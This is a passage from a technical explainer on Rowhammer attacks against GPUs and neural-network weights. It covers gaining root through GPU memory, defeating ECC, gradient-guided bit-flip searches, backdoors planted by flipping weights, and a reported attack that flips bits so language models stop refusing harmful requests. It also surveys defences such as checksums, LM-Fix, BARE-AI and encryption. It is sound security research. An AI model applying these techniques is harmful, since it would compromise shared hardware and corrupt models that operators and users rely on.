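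This last step exploits software bugs, so a driver update can fix it. The driver would have to check everything it receives from the GPU before using it. Keeping page tables permanently separate from user data would prevent the earlier steps, at least for known methods. Lin and colleagues confirmed the attack on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and reported it to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice.

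The attack also requires unified memory, a feature that moves data automatically between the CPU and GPU and that some virtual GPU configurations switch off. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker can learn certain kernel addresses through another side channel. They list MIG partitions and GPU confidential computing as "unknown".

### Tens of thousands of flips

Most activations in the earlier attacks went to decoy rows. *GPUHammer*, for example, activated 24 rows equally often, although only one or two of them were next to the target. CPU attacks had shown that activating the rows next to the target more often than the decoys was much more effective, but attempts to do the same on a GPU had largely failed.

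In *GPUThor*, published in August 2026, Lin and colleagues explain that GPUs often merge repeated requests for the same row into one activation, which saves time in normal use but stops the extra requests from hammering the row. The team found a form of access that the GPU does not merge. They also found that TRR intervenes much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which left longer gaps to exploit. Using both findings, they raised the number of activations for the important rows to 110,000 per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as in *GPUHammer*.

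The table shows results for four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, with ECC off and 24 hours of hammering per bank. A double flip is two wrong bits in the same 16-byte block.

| Card | Flips found with the older method | Flips found with GPUThor | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RTX A4000** | 23 | 18,192 | 73,000 | 13 |
| **RTX A4500** | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 15 |
| **RTX A5000** | 658 | 94,389 | 378,000 | 306 |
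| **RTX A6000** | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 53 |

The figures for flips per gigabyte are projections from four banks, which hold a quarter of a gigabyte on the three smaller cards and half a gigabyte on the A6000. The highest is close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the Blacksmith attack caused in DDR4.

The abstract's figure of up to 23,500 times more flips compares the A5000 with the original *GPUHammer* result on an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both methods on the same cards, the increase was 143 to 2,602 times.

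The larger number mainly saves an attacker time. Finding a suitable weak bit and taking over the page tables on the A6000 used to take almost 22 hours. With GPUThor it takes 1.1 minutes, so a cloud customer who rents a card for an hour can complete the attack.

### Why ECC repairs one flip but not three

Workstation GPUs use a type of ECC that corrects one wrong bit and detects two. A very simple code of this kind stores a single bit four times, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. If the original is 0000, flips have the following effects:

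| Flips | Stored pattern | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, the closest valid pattern |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid patterns are equally close |
| Three | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, because only one bit seems wrong |

Three flips cause silent data corruption because the controller adds a fourth error while trying to repair the data, then reports that it has corrected it.

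Practical codes protect many bits together and need far less extra space, but they have the same weakness. NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they observed that it uses one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data. A textbook code of this type needs nine check bits for 16 bytes, and one byte holds only eight, so the real design may differ from their description or fail to detect some double flips.

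ECC was an effective defence while attacks caused only a few flips per bank, because two weak bits were very unlikely to share a block. Once a bank has thousands of weak bits, some blocks will contain two. On the A5000, Lin and colleagues found two blocks with three weak bits.

### Outages and one silent error

They could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards did not let customers turn it on. They caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error in four banks.

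Attacking one bank for a day caused an average of 23.5 uncorrectable errors, each requiring a GPU reset. If each reset takes 18 minutes, as is typical for cloud machines, the GPU is unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. The estimate of one error every 20 minutes for the A5000 is based on its results without ECC.

The GPU normally responds to an uncorrectable error by replacing the affected row with a spare after the next reset. To keep measuring, Lin and colleagues bypassed this mechanism with a tool that an ordinary user couldn't run. The spares offer little protection because each bank has only eight. After the ninth error in a bank, the card reports itself as defective, which happened within 18 hours on the A6000. The owner could use that report to claim a free replacement under warranty.

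### Taking control with ECC on

Lin and colleagues also gained root access with ECC on, but under narrower conditions than the outages required. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes this as working on all four cards, but their paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

The attacker needed about four days to find suitable groups of weak bits. The search had to avoid triggering the bits in a group together, because that would have caused an error and led the GPU to replace the row. The final attack took less than two minutes. The experiment assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, because other users' programs would make its memory layout less predictable.

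Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in a useful position in a page-table entry. The GPU detects the error but keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds before it stops them. During this time the attacker can use the corrupted entry to change the operating system's record of who has root rights, which takes less than a millisecond. The GPU then crashes, but the attacker keeps control of the host. This works only with the IOMMU off, because the more elaborate attack through the driver, needed when it is on, takes longer than 10 milliseconds.

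The single silent error was more powerful because it didn't crash the GPU, which gave the attacker time to exploit the driver bugs from *GPUBreach* and gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. If the four banks are typical, an A6000 with 384 banks would have about a hundred such weak spots, but one case is far too few to estimate the rate reliably.

The table summarises what each attack achieved and which protections were in use.

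| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPUHammer** | Off | Not relevant | Damaged another user's model |
| **GDDRHammer and GeForge** | Off | Off | Full access to the host's memory |
| **GPUBreach** | Off | On | Control of the GPU's memory and root access on the host |
| **GPUThor, uncorrectable errors** | On | Off | GPU crashes and root access on the host |
| **GPUThor, silent error** | On | On | Root access on the host, from one weak spot on one card |

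### NVIDIA's advice and what it costs

NVIDIA published a security notice in July 2025, after *GPUHammer*. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, NVIDIA recommended turning on system-level ECC, which the memory controller manages.

ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on cards with GDDR6, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues found that ECC cut memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. These losses are modest for the protection ECC gives, but they explain why some operators leave it off. The *GPUBreach* team found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

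Lin and colleagues reported *GPUThor* to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA issued another notice on 21 August, four days before the paper appeared. A summary by the security site OffSeq, *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, recommends using ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers are due to present the attack in November 2026, and The Next Web reports that the exploit code will be released on 15 November. The release will make the attack much easier to copy, so anyone who runs one of these cards for several customers has until then to prepare.

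ECC and the IOMMU are still worth having, because together they stopped everything except the outages and the attack that used the silent error. ECC also lengthens an attacker's search for weak bits from about a minute to days.

Monitoring corrected errors can reveal an attack during those days, because hammering causes far more of them than normal use. But the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. An attacker's program can also read the counter. Lin and colleagues used it, and the slight delay each update causes, to locate weak bits that ECC was hiding.

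Stronger codes can correct more errors. Chipkill, which some servers use for CPU memory, can correct the errors caused when an entire memory chip fails. On a GPU, such a code would need more storage and bandwidth than the current one, and nobody has yet shown an efficient version for GDDR.

### Counting every activation

Two newer defences try to prevent the flips. With Refresh Management (RFM), the memory controller counts the activations in each bank and regularly gives the DRAM extra time to refresh rows at risk. Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) keeps a separate count for every row. When a count gets too high, the DRAM signals the controller to pause while it refreshes that row's neighbours. Decoys don't help an attacker against PRAC, because there is no short list of tracked rows to overflow.

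The DDR5 standards include both methods, and HBM3 includes RFM. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no commercial system using either, but their *GPUThor* paper reports RFM in some GDDR6X chips and suggests it as one possible reason their attack failed there. They recommend both methods for GPUs, although it is still unknown how much the methods would slow a GPU or how much memory they would use.

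RFM can also create a new side channel. Its extra refreshes depend on how heavily programs use the memory, so an attacker who can detect them learns something about what other programs are doing. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues exploited this on GPUs in *Not so Refreshing* (2025). PRAC could have a similar problem if other users can detect its pauses.

### HBM, GDDR7 and ECC inside the chip

No published attack has flipped bits on a GPU with HBM, the memory in most large data-centre accelerators. The table lists tests on graphics cards other than the four that were vulnerable to GPUThor.

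| Memory | Cards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **GDDR6** | RTX 3080 laptop, A10, L4, L40 and RTX Ada workstation cards, with GPUThor | No flips |
| **GDDR6** | 25 cards, in the research that Tom's Hardware describes | Most vulnerable |
| **GDDR6X** | RTX 4090, with GPUThor | No flips |
| **GDDR7** | Newer cards, in the research that Tom's Hardware describes | No successful attack |
| **HBM2** | A30, with GPUThor | No flips |
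| **HBM2e** | A100, with GPUHammer | No flips |

The GDDR6 results show that memory type alone doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable. The laptop RTX 3080 and the A10 belong to the same Ampere generation as the A6000, but GPUThor found no bit flips on them. They may contain chips from another manufacturer or with a different version of TRR. The test was also smaller than the main campaign. It covered 1 gigabyte per card and used patterns developed for other models.

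A failed attack is weak evidence that a card is safe. The A5000 produced 658 flips with the older method and 94,389 with the newer one. Researchers using special test equipment have also flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations, far fewer than the 110,000 that attacks on GDDR6 reach. However, TRR works differently in HBM2, and an attacker on an ordinary GPU has much less control over the memory than a laboratory tester.

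On-die ECC makes these tests even harder to interpret. It is built into the memory chips and corrects errors before the data reach the GPU's memory controller. HBM3 and GDDR7 include it, and according to *GPUHammer*, so does the HBM2e on the A100. A program that looks for flips on such a card reads only the corrected data, so finding none could mean either that the attack changed nothing or that ECC repaired single flips. The researchers switched off system-level ECC, but that doesn't disable on-die ECC.

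On CPU systems, a Rowhammer attack called Phoenix flipped bits in DDR5 memory despite its on-die ECC. Lin and colleagues expect that enough flips in one block could also defeat on-die ECC on GPUs, but they have not demonstrated this.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards have one tested advantage in handling errors. They can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, instead of stopping every user's work. This would make the outages from *GPUThor* less harmful if the attack worked on them, but it would not help against silent errors, which the GPU never detects.

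## What does a flipped bit do to a model?

The harm from a flipped bit depends mainly on the bit's position within a number. In most positions, a flip changes a weight too little to change the model's answers. In one position of a floating-point weight, a flip can make the weight thousands of times larger, or far more. Models that store weights as small integers have no such position, so an attacker usually has to flip several carefully chosen bits.

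### The same weight in three formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. Except for extremely small numbers and a few special codes, its value is

(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a constant that allows negative powers of 2. The 16-bit format FP16 has 5 exponent bits and a bias of 15. BF16, another 16-bit format common in language models, has 8 exponent bits and a bias of 127, so it covers a much larger range with less precision.

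FP16 stores a weight of 0.5, or 2⁻¹, with 14 (01110 in binary) in the exponent field. Flipping the field's leading bit changes the field to 30 (11110) and the weight to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. BF16 stores 0.5 with 126 (01111110) in the exponent field. The same flip changes the field to 254 (11111110) and the weight to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Most other flips are much less harmful. The table shows what a single flip does to the FP16 weight 0.5.

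| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| **Sign** | −0.5 |
| **Leading exponent bit** | 32,768 |
| **Second exponent bit** | 0.00195 |
| **Last exponent bit** | 1 |
| **First mantissa bit** | 0.75 |
| **Last mantissa bit** | 0.5005 |

In a signed 8-bit integer, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

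The software multiplies the integer by a scale factor, which many weights share, to get the actual weight. If the scale is 0.01, the flip changes the weight from 0.05 to −1.23. The developer normally chooses the scale so that 127 represents the largest weight in the group, so a flip can change a weight by at most slightly more than the size of that largest weight.

### Following the wrong value through a layer

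Suppose a neuron has the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 and the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. Its output is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.06

If a flip turns the FP16 weight 0.5 into 32,768, the neuron's output becomes 6,553.56. Every neuron in the next layer that uses this output multiplies it by its own weight. With a weight of 0.1, it contributes 655, while the other inputs each contribute about 1 or less. By the last layer, the scores depend almost entirely on the damaged neuron, and the model may give the same answer for nearly every image.

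Many language models rescale the values between layers, but this doesn't undo the damage from a flipped bit. If one of 4,096 values is 6,554 and the rest are around 1, dividing them all by their root mean square turns the large value into 64 and the others into about 0.01, so the useful information nearly disappears.

With BF16, the numbers can also exceed the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ and become infinite. Subtracting infinity from infinity produces a special value called "not a number", which spreads through the remaining layers. This ruins the output, but software can easily detect it.

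The effect also depends on the weight's sign. If the damaged weight is −32,768 and its input is positive, the neuron's total is a large negative number. ReLU replaces this with zero, so the neuron outputs zero, and a network can usually still work without one neuron.

A flipped bit does much less damage in an 8-bit weight. In the example with a scale of 0.01, the flip changes the contribution of an input of 0.2 from 0.01 to −0.246. In a neuron that adds up hundreds of products, this may not change the answer.

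### One flip in a floating-point model

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how many weights are vulnerable to a single flip. They studied 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights and defined the relative accuracy drop as

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, for example from 80% to below 72%. For the eight smallest models, they tested every bit of every weight. Doing this for VGG-16 would have taken about 942 days, so for the large models they flipped only the leading exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights.

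In most of the models, 40% to 50% of the weights were vulnerable. The proportion is close to half because ReLU neutralises most of the damaged negative weights. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the proportion of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%.

Only flips from 0 to 1 caused this much damage. In one classifier, 1,185,964 flips from 0 to 1 were harmful, and no flips from 1 to 0 were. Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, so their leading exponent bit is 0, and a flip from 1 to 0 elsewhere in the exponent can only make them smaller in magnitude. A memory cell that flips only from 1 to 0 is therefore of little use to an attacker targeting such a model.

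An attacker who can flip the leading exponent bit of a random weight in VGG-16 has a 42% chance of success without knowing anything else about the model. If the bit within the weight is also random, the chance falls to about 1.3% (42% / 32), because each weight has 32 bits. For a 16-bit format, the chance would be about twice as high if the same share of weights were vulnerable.

Hong and colleagues then simulated Rowhammer attacks on VGG-16, using bit flips recorded from 12 memory configurations. The attacker couldn't choose which bits flipped and made up to 300 attempts per run. Of the 25 runs for each configuration, an average of 15.6 cut the model's accuracy by more than 10%. The most vulnerable memory had 24 such runs, and a much less vulnerable memory had one. Only 6 of the 300 total runs crashed the program. The simulation confined the flips to the victim's program, but a real attacker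 with so little control might also damage other software.

In a small digit classifier, 49% of the weights were vulnerable, but an 8-bit version had no vulnerable weights. Random flips are therefore a serious threat to floating-point models but a minor one to 8-bit models.

### Choosing which bits to flip

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that 8-bit models are still vulnerable to flips of chosen bits. The difficulty is finding the right bits. The weights of ResNet-18, for example, fill 93.5 million bits, and there are nearly 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 of them.

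The search relies on gradients, which developers also use to train networks. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss, the measure of the model's error, rises as the weight increases. Multiplying it by the change in the weight gives an estimate of the damage:

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

If a weight is stored as the integer 5 with a scale of 0.01, and its gradient is −0.5, flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 1.28, so the loss should rise by about 0.64. Flipping the lowest bit lowers the weight by 0.01 and raises the loss by 0.005. Flipping the bit worth 64 from 0 to 1 would raise the weight by 0.64 and reduce the loss by 0.32.

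In each round, the search uses the gradients to pick the most promising bit in every layer. It flips each of these bits in turn, runs the model to measure the actual loss, and restores the bit. It then keeps the single flip that raised the loss most and starts the next round with the damaged model.

The test runs are necessary because gradients accurately predict the effect of only small changes to a weight, and flipping a top bit is a large change. The attacker also has to recalculate the gradients after every flip, because each flip changes the effect of the next. The attack requires the model's weights and a few hundred sample images, but not the training data or the correct labels.

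The table gives the median number of flips that reduced accuracy on ImageNet below 0.2%. Random guessing among its 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

| Model | Accuracy before | Bits in the weights | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet** | 56.1% | 489 million | 17 |
| **ResNet-18** | 69.5% | 94 million | 13 |
| **ResNet-34** | 73.1% | 174 million | 11 |
| **ResNet-50** | 75.8% | 204 million | 11 |

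By contrast, 100 random flips lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by less than one percentage point. Neither larger models nor models with fewer bits per weight were safer. On a set of small colour photographs, most networks with 4, 6 or 8 bits per weight needed fewer than 20 flips, although one run took 50.

The layer in which bits flip can also matter. Twenty flips in the first layer of VGG-16 reduced it to random guessing among ten classes, while 20 in the last layer left it 84.6% accurate. An early error passes through every later layer and can grow. In the ResNet models, however, the most harmful bits were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

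All these flips were simulated. The search assumed that the attacker could flip any bit, and it covered only the integers, not their scale factors. Scale factors are often floating-point numbers, so a flip in the exponent of one could damage all the weights that share that scale factor.

### Two to 24 flips in real memory

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) carried out the attack on real machines using Rowhammer. The attacker was an ordinary user on the same computer as the model, knew the model's weights and could read the file containing them. The model ran from main memory, not GPU memory.

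Bits in real memory flip only at weak cells, so the attacker first tested their own memory to find out which bits would flip and in which direction. The search then considered only weights that could be moved onto a suitable weak cell. Each model had many different sets of bits that would work, which made this restriction less of an obstacle.

Yao and colleagues attacked 12 network architectures for recognising images or speech, all with 8-bit weights. Flipping between 2 and 24 bits reduced each one to random guessing, and the attack took minutes. Accidental extra flips lessened the damage, so the attack had to be precise.

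Somebody will probably notice a model that guesses at random, so attackers who want to remain undetected have a reason to prefer a backdoor.

### Adding a backdoor through memory

An attacker who triggers a backdoor with a fault in the computing logic has to inject that fault each time. With Rowhammer, the attacker flips bits in the weights once, and any image with the chosen trigger then activates the backdoor while the flipped bits remain in memory.

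In earlier attacks, the attacker first worked out the best bits to flip and then looked for memory where those bits would flip. OneFlip (2025) reduced the number of flips needed to plant a backdoor to one, in a model with 32-bit floating-point weights. But hammering can flip all the weak cells in a row, not just the one the attacker wants, and the extra flips can ruin both the backdoor and the model's normal accuracy.

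*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order. It first recorded every flip that hammering caused in each page of memory, then looked for a way to place the model's weights on these pages so that all the flips together would produce a backdoor. The trigger was a 10×10-pixel square in the corner of a 32×32 image.

They used real bit flips in three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers and repeated two earlier attacks for comparison. The table shows the results for ResNet-20, which was about 90% to 91% accurate before the attacks.

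| Attack | Weights | Flips | Success with the trigger | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ROBBIN** | 8-bit integers | 70 to 86 | About 90% | 85.4% on average |
| **Don't Knock (2023)** | 8-bit integers | 100 to 115 | 83.1% to 87.0% | 80.4% on average |
| **ROBBIN** | 32-bit floating point | Many, over dozens of pages | About 90% | About 85% |
| **OneFlip, second module** | 32-bit floating point | One intended, plus accidental flips | 83.2% | 77.7% |
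| **OneFlip, third module** | 32-bit floating point | One intended, plus accidental flips | 66.7% | 64.2% |

OneFlip performed well on the first module, which had the fewest weak cells. On the larger VGG-16, the attack cut normal accuracy from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. A competing team produced these results, using its own trigger and hammering for long enough to make the flips repeatable. A gentler attack might cause fewer accidental flips but would be less reliable.

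The flips account for only part of the success rate of about 90%. In an undamaged ResNet-20, the trigger alone caused the intended wrong answer 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. The attacker had optimised the trigger to do this, and it covered about a tenth of the image. On the module where Roy and colleagues measured this, the flips raised the success rate by 33 and 41 percentage points respectively.

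They also attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the trigger worked 97.7% of the time and normal accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. The 88.8% is much higher than the 76% that Rakin and colleagues report for the same architecture, so it may be top-five accuracy, where the right label only has to be among the model's top five. They also don't say whether this test used real flips.

### Flips in language models

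In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) simulated bit-flip attacks on small language models. Flipping 100 bits cut the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 67.3% to 22% and of Qwen3-0.6B from 67.8% to 15%. BERT-Large, an older model for analysing text, fell from 91% to 1.25% after 200 flips. They also cite an attack that needed fewer than ten flips to make a version of Llama-3.2-1B useless.

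These counts are small for models with around a billion weights, but they are plausible. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a one in 16 chance of hitting the leading exponent bit, and the resulting huge value passes through every later layer. A language model also feeds each token it generates back into itself, so one wrong token can affect the rest of the answer.

Bit flips can change a model's behaviour without making it useless. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack called PrisonBreak used fewer than 25 flips to make language models stop refusing harmful requests.

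The evidence for language models is weaker than for image classifiers in one respect. DeepHammer and ROBBIN placed image classifiers on real weak cells, while Rahaman and colleagues changed the language models' weights in software. Their flip counts show how fragile the models are, but not how long an attacker would need to cause the same flips in a server's memory.

### Does the attacker need to know the weights?

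An attacker can download the weights of a public model, but the gradient search works best if this copy matches the one in the victim's memory. Different 8-bit versions of the same model can use different scale factors and store different integers, so the most harmful bits to flip in one version may do less damage in another.

Fine-tuning offers only limited protection. Hong and colleagues took two public image classifiers, kept the first ten layers unchanged and retrained the rest to recognise traffic signs or flowers. All the vulnerable weights they found in the unchanged layers were still vulnerable in the new models, and so were more than half of those in the retrained layers. An attacker who knows only the original model can therefore find useful targets in the fine-tuned one.

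For a private 8-bit model, the attacker would first have to steal the weights. A partial copy might be enough to guide the search for damaging bits, but an attacker searching with the wrong values could also pick harmless ones. Knowing the weights matters much less for a floating-point model because so many of its weights are vulnerable.

### Do the weights land on weak cells?

A 4-kilobyte page has 32,768 bits. To flip one particular bit of a model, the attacker needs a page with a weak cell at that bit's position, and the cell has to flip in the right direction. The attacker also has to get the operating system to put the weights in that page.

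This is easy for floating-point models. A page has only 1,024 positions for a 32-bit weight, and a large model has vulnerable weights in all of them. In the simulations by Hong and colleagues, an attacker had to hammer between 4 and 4,679 rows to find a suitable cell, with a median of 64. At 200 milliseconds per row, the median search takes 13 seconds and the longest about 16 minutes.

An attack that needs a dozen specific bits is harder, because each bit needs its own matching weak cell and accidental flips become more likely. In *ROBBIN*, each hammered page of the 8-bit models had between 4 and 20 flips on average. The share of pages with at least one weak cell ranged from 7.1% on one module to 60.9% on another. An attack designed for one module may therefore fail on another, even if both computers run the same model.

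On GPUs, the attacks on page tables let an attacker write anywhere in the GPU's memory, so the attacker doesn't need a weak cell for each weight. ECC makes flipping the weights' bits directly much harder, because the chosen bits usually lie far apart and ECC can repair each one.

### How long do the flips last?

Rowhammer changes the copy of the model in DRAM but not the file on the drive. Reloading the file therefore removes both the damage and the evidence of it, so an investigator who reloads the model before inspecting the copy in memory sees only clean weights.

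Restarting the program doesn't always reload the weights from the drive, because operating systems keep recently used files in DRAM and the new program may receive the same damaged copy. An operator has to make sure the weights come from the drive or another source the attacker could not change.

Reloading the weights regularly limits how long an attack's damage lasts but doesn't prevent the attack. Yao and colleagues needed only minutes for the final stage of theirs, so a model reloaded once a day could spend most of the day damaged. A reload may also move the weights to different memory, which would force the attacker to position them again.

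### Checking the model with a fixed question

A simple way to detect flips is to compute a checksum of all the weights and compare it with a stored value. For an ordinary language model with a single user, computing the checksum reads about as much memory as generating one token. However, a checksum can't detect errors in the arithmetic or in the program, such as the instruction that *GPUBreach* altered.

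LM-Fix checks a model for errors by giving it a fixed input, having it generate one token and comparing the numbers in the final layer with a stored reference. Any difference counts as an error. The check runs after the model has written an answer but before the user receives it.

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten language models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters and simulated 500,000 single flips in each. Longer test inputs found more of the flips but took more time.

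| Length of the test input | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| **1 token** | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| **200 tokens** | 91% to 99.8% | 1% to 7.7% |
| **1,000 tokens** | 97% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The LM-Fix abstract reports a detection rate of more than 94%, but five of the ten models fell below that with 200 tokens. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and did not meaningfully affect how well the models predicted text. When several bits flipped at once, the detection rate was close to 100%. LM-Fix also detected every tested version of two published attacks that remove refusals.

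Those attacks were not designed to avoid the check. An attacker who knows the test input could look for flips that leave its result unchanged, and Tahmasivand and colleagues did not test this. In a mixture-of-experts model, the check would also miss damage in any expert that the test input isn't routed to. Regularly changing to a new secret input would make evasion harder, but the operator would need a trusted copy of the model to calculate each new reference.

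The comparison also has to be exact. Changes in software, hardware or the number of requests processed together can alter the rounding of floating-point numbers, which might cause a false alarm. The operator would have to keep these conditions constant during the test.

To save time, an operator can run the check every few minutes instead of after every answer. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite *GPUHammer* to argue that this is safe because Rowhammer is slow. However, *GPUThor* has since cut the time from hours to about a minute, and an attacker can also do the slow search in advance, in their own memory. Users could therefore receive many wrong answers between two checks.

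### Watching each layer for unusual values

BARE-AI monitors ordinary requests instead of sending the model a test question. Counters in the accelerator record statistics for each layer, such as how many outputs are close to zero and how widely the values vary. A small classifier compares these with statistics from the undamaged model.

In simulations, the monitor detected 91% to 98% of attacks on image models and 74% to 95% of those on language models. It caught 95% to 98% of flips in the exponent but only 70% to 75% of flips in the mantissa, which usually do less harm. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that it adds less than 4% to the chip's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the running time.

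Rahaman and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy using a combination of three classifiers running in software on a GPU, but they calculated its overhead for a much smaller neural network that would fit on the chip. Their results don't establish that the smaller version detects attacks equally well.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. The false alarm rate was about 3% to 4% in tests with a few random flips. At that rate, a monitor checking every image from a 30-frame-per-second camera would raise a false alarm about once a second. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but the system would then react more slowly to a real attack.

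Rahaman and colleagues also tested attackers who knew which statistics the monitor used and chose flips that disturbed them as little as possible. Detection stayed at 93.8% or higher. This is better evidence than a test with attackers unaware of the monitor, although the defenders designed the experiment. The attacks aimed to reduce accuracy. A backdoor may be harder to detect because the layers can behave almost normally until the trigger appears.

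Another defence, NeuroPots, uses decoy neurons to detect attacks. The decoys are useful only if the attacker can't tell them from ordinary neurons, which is harder to ensure when the attacker has the full model.

### Repairing the weights

LM-Fix stores extra data from which it can recalculate damaged weights. Suppose it has recorded that 3 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ = 23. If w₂ is 4 and a flip has damaged w₁, solving the equation gives w₁ = 5. LM-Fix first identifies the damaged rows and columns of a layer, then solves a larger system of such equations. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer exactly.

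The extra data takes up between 1.9% and 5% of the model's memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. The extra data needs protection too, since an attacker who flips bits in it could make the repair fail.

BARE-AI stores only the average and standard deviation of each layer's weights. When it flags a layer as suspect, it replaces every weight unusually far from the average with that average. This works well on image classifiers damaged by extreme values. For example, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. Language models hardly recovered, with Llama-3.2-1B going from 22% to 27% and BERT-Large from 1.25% to 9%.

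The method is poorly suited to flipped signs. If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a weight of 0.4 is four standard deviations from the average, and so is the −0.4 it becomes after a sign flip. The filter can't distinguish the damaged weight from an undamaged one of the same size, and would replace either with zero.

The reported results for sign flips are also inconsistent. Rahaman and colleagues describe an attack that reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 29.3%, but they give the accuracy after repair as 46.9% in one place and 94.1% in another. The lower figure is more credible because the undamaged model scored 93.1%.

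### Limiting the damage in advance

Converting a floating-point model to 8-bit integers prevents any single bit flip from ruining it and makes it smaller and faster. An attacker who has the weights can still ruin the model with about a dozen flips. Rakin and colleagues tried training a network to withstand deliberately chosen flips, but it became no more robust because its 93 million bits always included others that would do harm if flipped.

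Capping each layer's outputs makes floating-point models less vulnerable to bit flips. Hong and colleagues set the cap at the largest value each layer produced on normal images, so that it would cut off only abnormal values. The share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 5% in AlexNet and from 41% to 12% in VGG-16, without retraining or loss of accuracy. A lower cap brought AlexNet's share down to 3% but reduced its accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

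The operating system could also keep weights out of memory pages with known weak cells. When Roy and colleagues excluded all such pages on one module, ResNet-20 returned to its normal accuracy of 91%, and the trigger was no more effective than on an undamaged model. On their three modules, this would make between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory unavailable to model weights, although other data could still use it.

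This protection depends on knowing where the weak cells are. On the RTX A5000 graphics card, a list of them made with the older hammering method would have missed more than 99% of the flips that *GPUThor* found.

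## Does encrypting memory and isolating the accelerator stop these attacks?

Cryptography can prevent an attacker from reading a model in DRAM, and it can detect a changed bit before the chip uses it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs offer part of this protection as confidential computing, which aims to keep out even the machine's owner. Confidential computing blocks several of the attacks above, often with only a modest slowdown, but it doesn't hide a chip's power draw or electromagnetic radiation. In 2025, researchers also used equipment costing less than $1,000 to forge the proof customers use to check that they are protected.

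### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Protected memory can offer three guarantees. Secrecy means that someone who reads the memory can't work out what the data are. Integrity means that the chip can detect changes to the data. Freshness means that it can also detect when someone has put back an older version.

Encryption provides secrecy. Many designs use counter mode, in which the chip generates a string of random-looking bits, called a pad, and combines it with the data:

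stored data = data XOR AES(key, address and version number)

XOR flips each data bit where the pad has a 1. The version number rises by one whenever the chip writes to that address, so the chip never uses the same pad twice. The chip can compute the pad while it waits for DRAM, which hides most of the delay.

Encryption of this kind doesn't stop bit flips, because an attacker can change a chosen bit of a weight without being able to read the weight. Suppose a weight is 5, or 00000101, and the pad is 10110010. The memory then holds 10110111. If an attacker flips the top bit with Rowhammer, the chip reads 00110111, applies the pad and gets 10000101, which is −123.

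To provide integrity, the chip stores a short tag next to each block of data. It computes the tag from the encrypted data, the address, the version number and a secret key. An attacker without the key has about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing a valid 64-bit tag. When three bits flip, ECC can mistakenly flip a fourth while trying to correct the error, whereas a tag exposes any number of flips. The tag can't correct them, so the chip has to stop or reload the data.

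Tags alone don't ensure that data is current. An attacker could record a block with its tag and version number, wait until the chip has updated all three, and then put the old ones back. The old ones still match each other, so an attacker could restore an earlier version of a model that had a known flaw.

The chip could prevent this by keeping every version number on the die, but a general-purpose processor has far too many of them, so it uses a hash tree. It computes a tag for each group of version numbers, then a tag for each group of those tags, and so on up to a single root value, which it keeps on the die. An old version number doesn't match the tags above it, and the attacker can't change the root to hide the mismatch.

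### Why neural networks make this cheaper

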